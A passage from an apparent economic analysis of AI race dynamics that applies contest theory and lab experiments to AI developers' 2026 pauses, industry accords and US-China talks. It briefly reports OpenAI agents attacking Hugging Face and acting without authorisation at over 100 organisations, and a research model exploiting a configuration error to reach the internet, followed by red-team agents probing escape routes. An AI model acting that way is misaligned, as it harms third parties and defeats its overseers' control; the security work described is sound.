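| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 1,208 | −52 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 2,934 | −215 |

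Participants each spent about the same however many opponents they had, unlike rivals in equilibrium, so nine of them together spent almost three times what the prize was worth.

The contest has only one equilibrium, in which everyone spends the same. In experiments, participants in identical positions spent very different amounts, and the same person's spending changed from round to round. Average spending fell with experience but stayed above the equilibrium. People who had just won tended to spend more in the next round, and risk-averse people spent less than others. In one experiment, women spent 25% more than men.

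Contest theory does better at predicting the direction of changes. Most experiments support its predictions about how spending responds to the conditions of the contest, such as the prediction that unequal rivals spend less in total. It also does better in some other kinds of contest, including rank-order tournaments, in which the best performance wins. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) covers these tournaments, and Sheremeta reports that average effort in them is close to the prediction. Performance in these tournaments is usually effort plus luck, which is also one basis for the difference form, so the large excess may partly be a feature of lotteries.

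### Why participants overspend

One explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes. Someone who did not understand the game might pick a random amount between nothing and all their money, so people with more money would overspend more. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four who competed for a prize of 120, where each player's equilibrium spending is 22.5. Participants who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20.

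Economists still disagree about exactly how the money people start with affects their spending. Sheremeta fitted a straight line to the 30 experiments. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment on his survey by Chowdhury and Moffatt, points out that the theory of mistakes predicts a rise in spending that tapers off, and that in one experiment by Baik and colleagues, spending rose and then fell.

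Others may enjoy winning. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, participants played for a prize worth nothing, and more than 40% of them still paid to compete. Those who did also tended to spend more when the prize was real. Sheremeta acknowledges that some may have felt the experimenter expected them to bid. A third group seems to care about doing better than other participants. Mago and co-authors classified 67% of their participants as status-seekers.

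Mistakes also reduce the average payoff only a little. If rival 2 spends 25 on a prize of 100, rival 1 nets 25 on average by spending 25 and about 20 by spending 43. A participant who sees only whether it won or lost could take a long time to notice the difference.

Misjudging probabilities does not explain the excess spending between two rivals. People tend to overrate small chances and underrate larger ones, but under a standard formula for this tendency, two rivals would each spend only 13 on a prize of 100.

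### What carries over to companies and states

Companies and governments decide in groups, so they should spend closer to the equilibrium than individuals do. In Sheremeta and Zhang's experiment, individuals spent 95% more than the equilibrium. Teams of two spent 25% less than individuals, which was still about 46% more than the equilibrium.

Participants also spent less when they had earned their money first, and when they received it in small amounts instead of all at once. AI developers often spend money that investors gave them in very large amounts. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If the experiments are a guide, such sums encourage overspending, though professional investors watch companies more closely than experimenters watch participants.

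The most hopeful finding is that two contestants who could communicate usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Companies are less free to make such agreements, because a joint slowdown could count as a cartel. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Governments can talk without this difficulty, but they have more trouble checking what the other side does.

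None of these experiments includes a catastrophe, and the participants know exactly what the prize is. Even so, a researcher who saw only the average spending would misread it. When the prize is 100 and the decisiveness r is 1, two rivals who each spend 43 appear to be in equilibrium with a prize of 172 or an r of 1.72. Nobody can look up the true prize or r for AI developers.

### OpenAI's pauses

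In the simplest contest, with one prize and no catastrophe, a company has no reason to slow down alone unless its costs or its prize change. If the model adds a risk of shared catastrophe, the company has a reason to slow down when it thinks its own systems have become more dangerous and that waiting would help. In a trust game, it slows down when it expects its rivals to do the same, and it speeds up again if they don't.

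In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also found that its next model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to the company's research and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

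OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, then closed the routes they found for escaping and reaching the internet. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them that it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

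These pauses fit all three models. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The company bears these losses itself, so they would restrain it even in a contest with no shared danger. The pauses were also short. In Gan's fitted model, if one of three level laboratories delayed by two weeks and its rivals did not, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to 32.6%. OpenAI's conduct is therefore evidence only against the most extreme contest, in which level rivals could lose everything by falling slightly behind.

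### Amodei's essay and the accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman agreed almost at once, and Elon Musk supported the idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Donald Trump was sceptical, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, later disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Nvidia would receive fewer chip orders if laboratories built fewer new models.

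We would expect this kind of agreement in a trust game, since each company wants to reassure the others. But rivals in a plain winner-take-all contest would also welcome a general slowdown, though each would then like to break it. In either game, a company gives up little by saying that everyone should slow down. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that such talk did unsettle some customers, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than a slower model.

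The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside evaluators and give a board committee oversight. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets no common auditor or testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as corporate self-policing, and Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

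The accord does not limit speed, so Gan's model implies that it leaves the incentive to race in place. A company that cared only about winning and one that feared a catastrophe could both sign it without giving up much. Companies might also sign to avoid or shape stricter rules, since Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the measures could later become law. On 3 December the signatories accepted deadlines for carrying out the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives these as 31 December for the internal team and the external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards. Missing them would show that a company's commitment was weak, but we still could not tell why a company that met them had signed.

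### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

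Here a company slowed down although no obvious failure needed repair. The delay was partial because smaller research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Gan's formulas show what a full six-week delay would require if the two other laboratories did not respond, again with V = 300 and B = 100.

| Decisiveness k | Chance of winning after the delay | A 75% catastrophe risk must fall to | A 10% catastrophe risk must fall to |
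|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 32.2% | 74.5% | 8.1% |
| 0.075 | 31.1% | 74.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.15 | 28.9% | 73.1% | 3.3% |

A developer that thinks a catastrophe is likely can justify six more weeks of safety work by expecting only a small improvement. A developer that puts the risk at 10% has to believe that the delay would remove between a fifth and two thirds of that risk, depending on k. Both could make the same announcement. If rivals matched the delay, the 10% risk would need to fall only to 9.7%, because nobody's chance of winning would change.

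That explains why a cautious company would want others to join it. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and called for common standards, so that careful companies would not lose to faster ones. They did not announce a delay of their own. Amodei wants federal law to limit speed because he doubts that voluntary measures would cover everyone. Such a law would be essential in a prisoner's dilemma but perhaps not in a trust game.

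Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its delay if security had not improved enough by January. The length of the delay therefore depended on Anthropic's own progress, not on whether OpenAI or Google slowed down. This counts against reading the delay as a move in a trust game, and is closer to how a company would act if it thought it could reduce the danger by itself.

But there are other explanations:

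- **Influence over regulation.** David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this account, since companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is public.
- **Cost.** Each new model costs more than the last. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slower race would suit the laboratories because investors could see more clearly how they will make a profit.
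- **Reputation.** The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's share listing, when a careful image was especially valuable.

The share price does not settle which of these is right. It rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but on the same day a broker gave the shares a favourable first rating and the company joined an MSCI share index. In Gan's model with k = 0.075, a laboratory that survives is worth 100 even if it loses, and winning adds 300. If no catastrophe happens, the delay alone would therefore lower its expected payoff only from 200 to about 193, a change that would be easy to miss among other news.

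### The United States and China

Governments show the same mixture of rivalry and cooperation. In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration to protect the supply chains behind AI, partly by stopping the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. That same week, Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the two sides wanted to find ways to warn each other of safety problems and to share testing methods. An emergency channel they had discussed in September was not yet working.

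Two states in a winner-take-all contest could want such a channel as much as two states in a trust game, because a misunderstanding could lead to war no matter which state is ahead. An offer to verify limits on training would better distinguish the two cases, but neither side is known to have made one in these talks.

### Why conduct does not reveal beliefs

Suppose an observer knows exactly how much two equal rivals spend. In the ratio form, with a shared catastrophe that neither can influence, each spends

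x = r(1 − q)G/4

where q is the believed risk and G is the gap between winning and losing. The observer can work out the product of the three unknowns but not the unknowns themselves. Each of these pairs of rivals spends 25:

| Gap between winning and losing | Decisiveness r | Believed risk q | Excess over the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0% | None |
| 250 | 0.5 | 20% | None |
| 100 | 2 | 50% | None |
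| 58 | 1 | 0% | 72% |

The last pair overspends as much as the median experiment. Gan's fit had a similar problem with two of these quantities, the prize and decisiveness. Growth in spending does little to distinguish the possible causes, since a larger prize, a more decisive contest, a lower estimate of the danger or more money from investors could each produce it.

Other observations could distinguish between them. Decisiveness (r) is in principle the easiest to estimate, because its effects are visible in results. If companies that spend twice as much as a rival get ahead two thirds of the time, r is about 1, though it may change close to AGI.

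Share prices could then help estimate the prize. If news that a rival has taken the lead lowers a company's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and its value by $8 billion, investors put the gap between winning and losing at about $80 billion. But shares are worth nothing in a catastrophe that kills everyone, so investors have already discounted this figure for that risk, and it again combines G with q.

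How much risk a developer believes it faces is the hardest to observe. The amount it gives up for safety depends on how much it thinks the sacrifice will lower the risk, how bad a catastrophe would be and how much of the harm would fall on the company itself. Written forecasts from before a decision would be better evidence than the sacrifice. Amodei proposes independent assessors who would work inside companies with the same access as employees. They could compare a company's forecasts with its public statements.

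To tell a trust game from an ordinary contest, an observer would need to see how a company reacts to reliable news about a rival. In the basic contest with a prize of 100, a company that learns its rival has cut effort from 25 to 5 does best to cut its own only to 17.4, which gives it a 78% chance of winning. In a trust game, it would match the cut. A company that slows down because it trusts its rivals should speed up if they refuse to follow, while one that slows down because it fears its own systems should not. If Anthropic extends its delay beyond January even though its rivals keep up their pace, trust in them will be a poor explanation for the delay.
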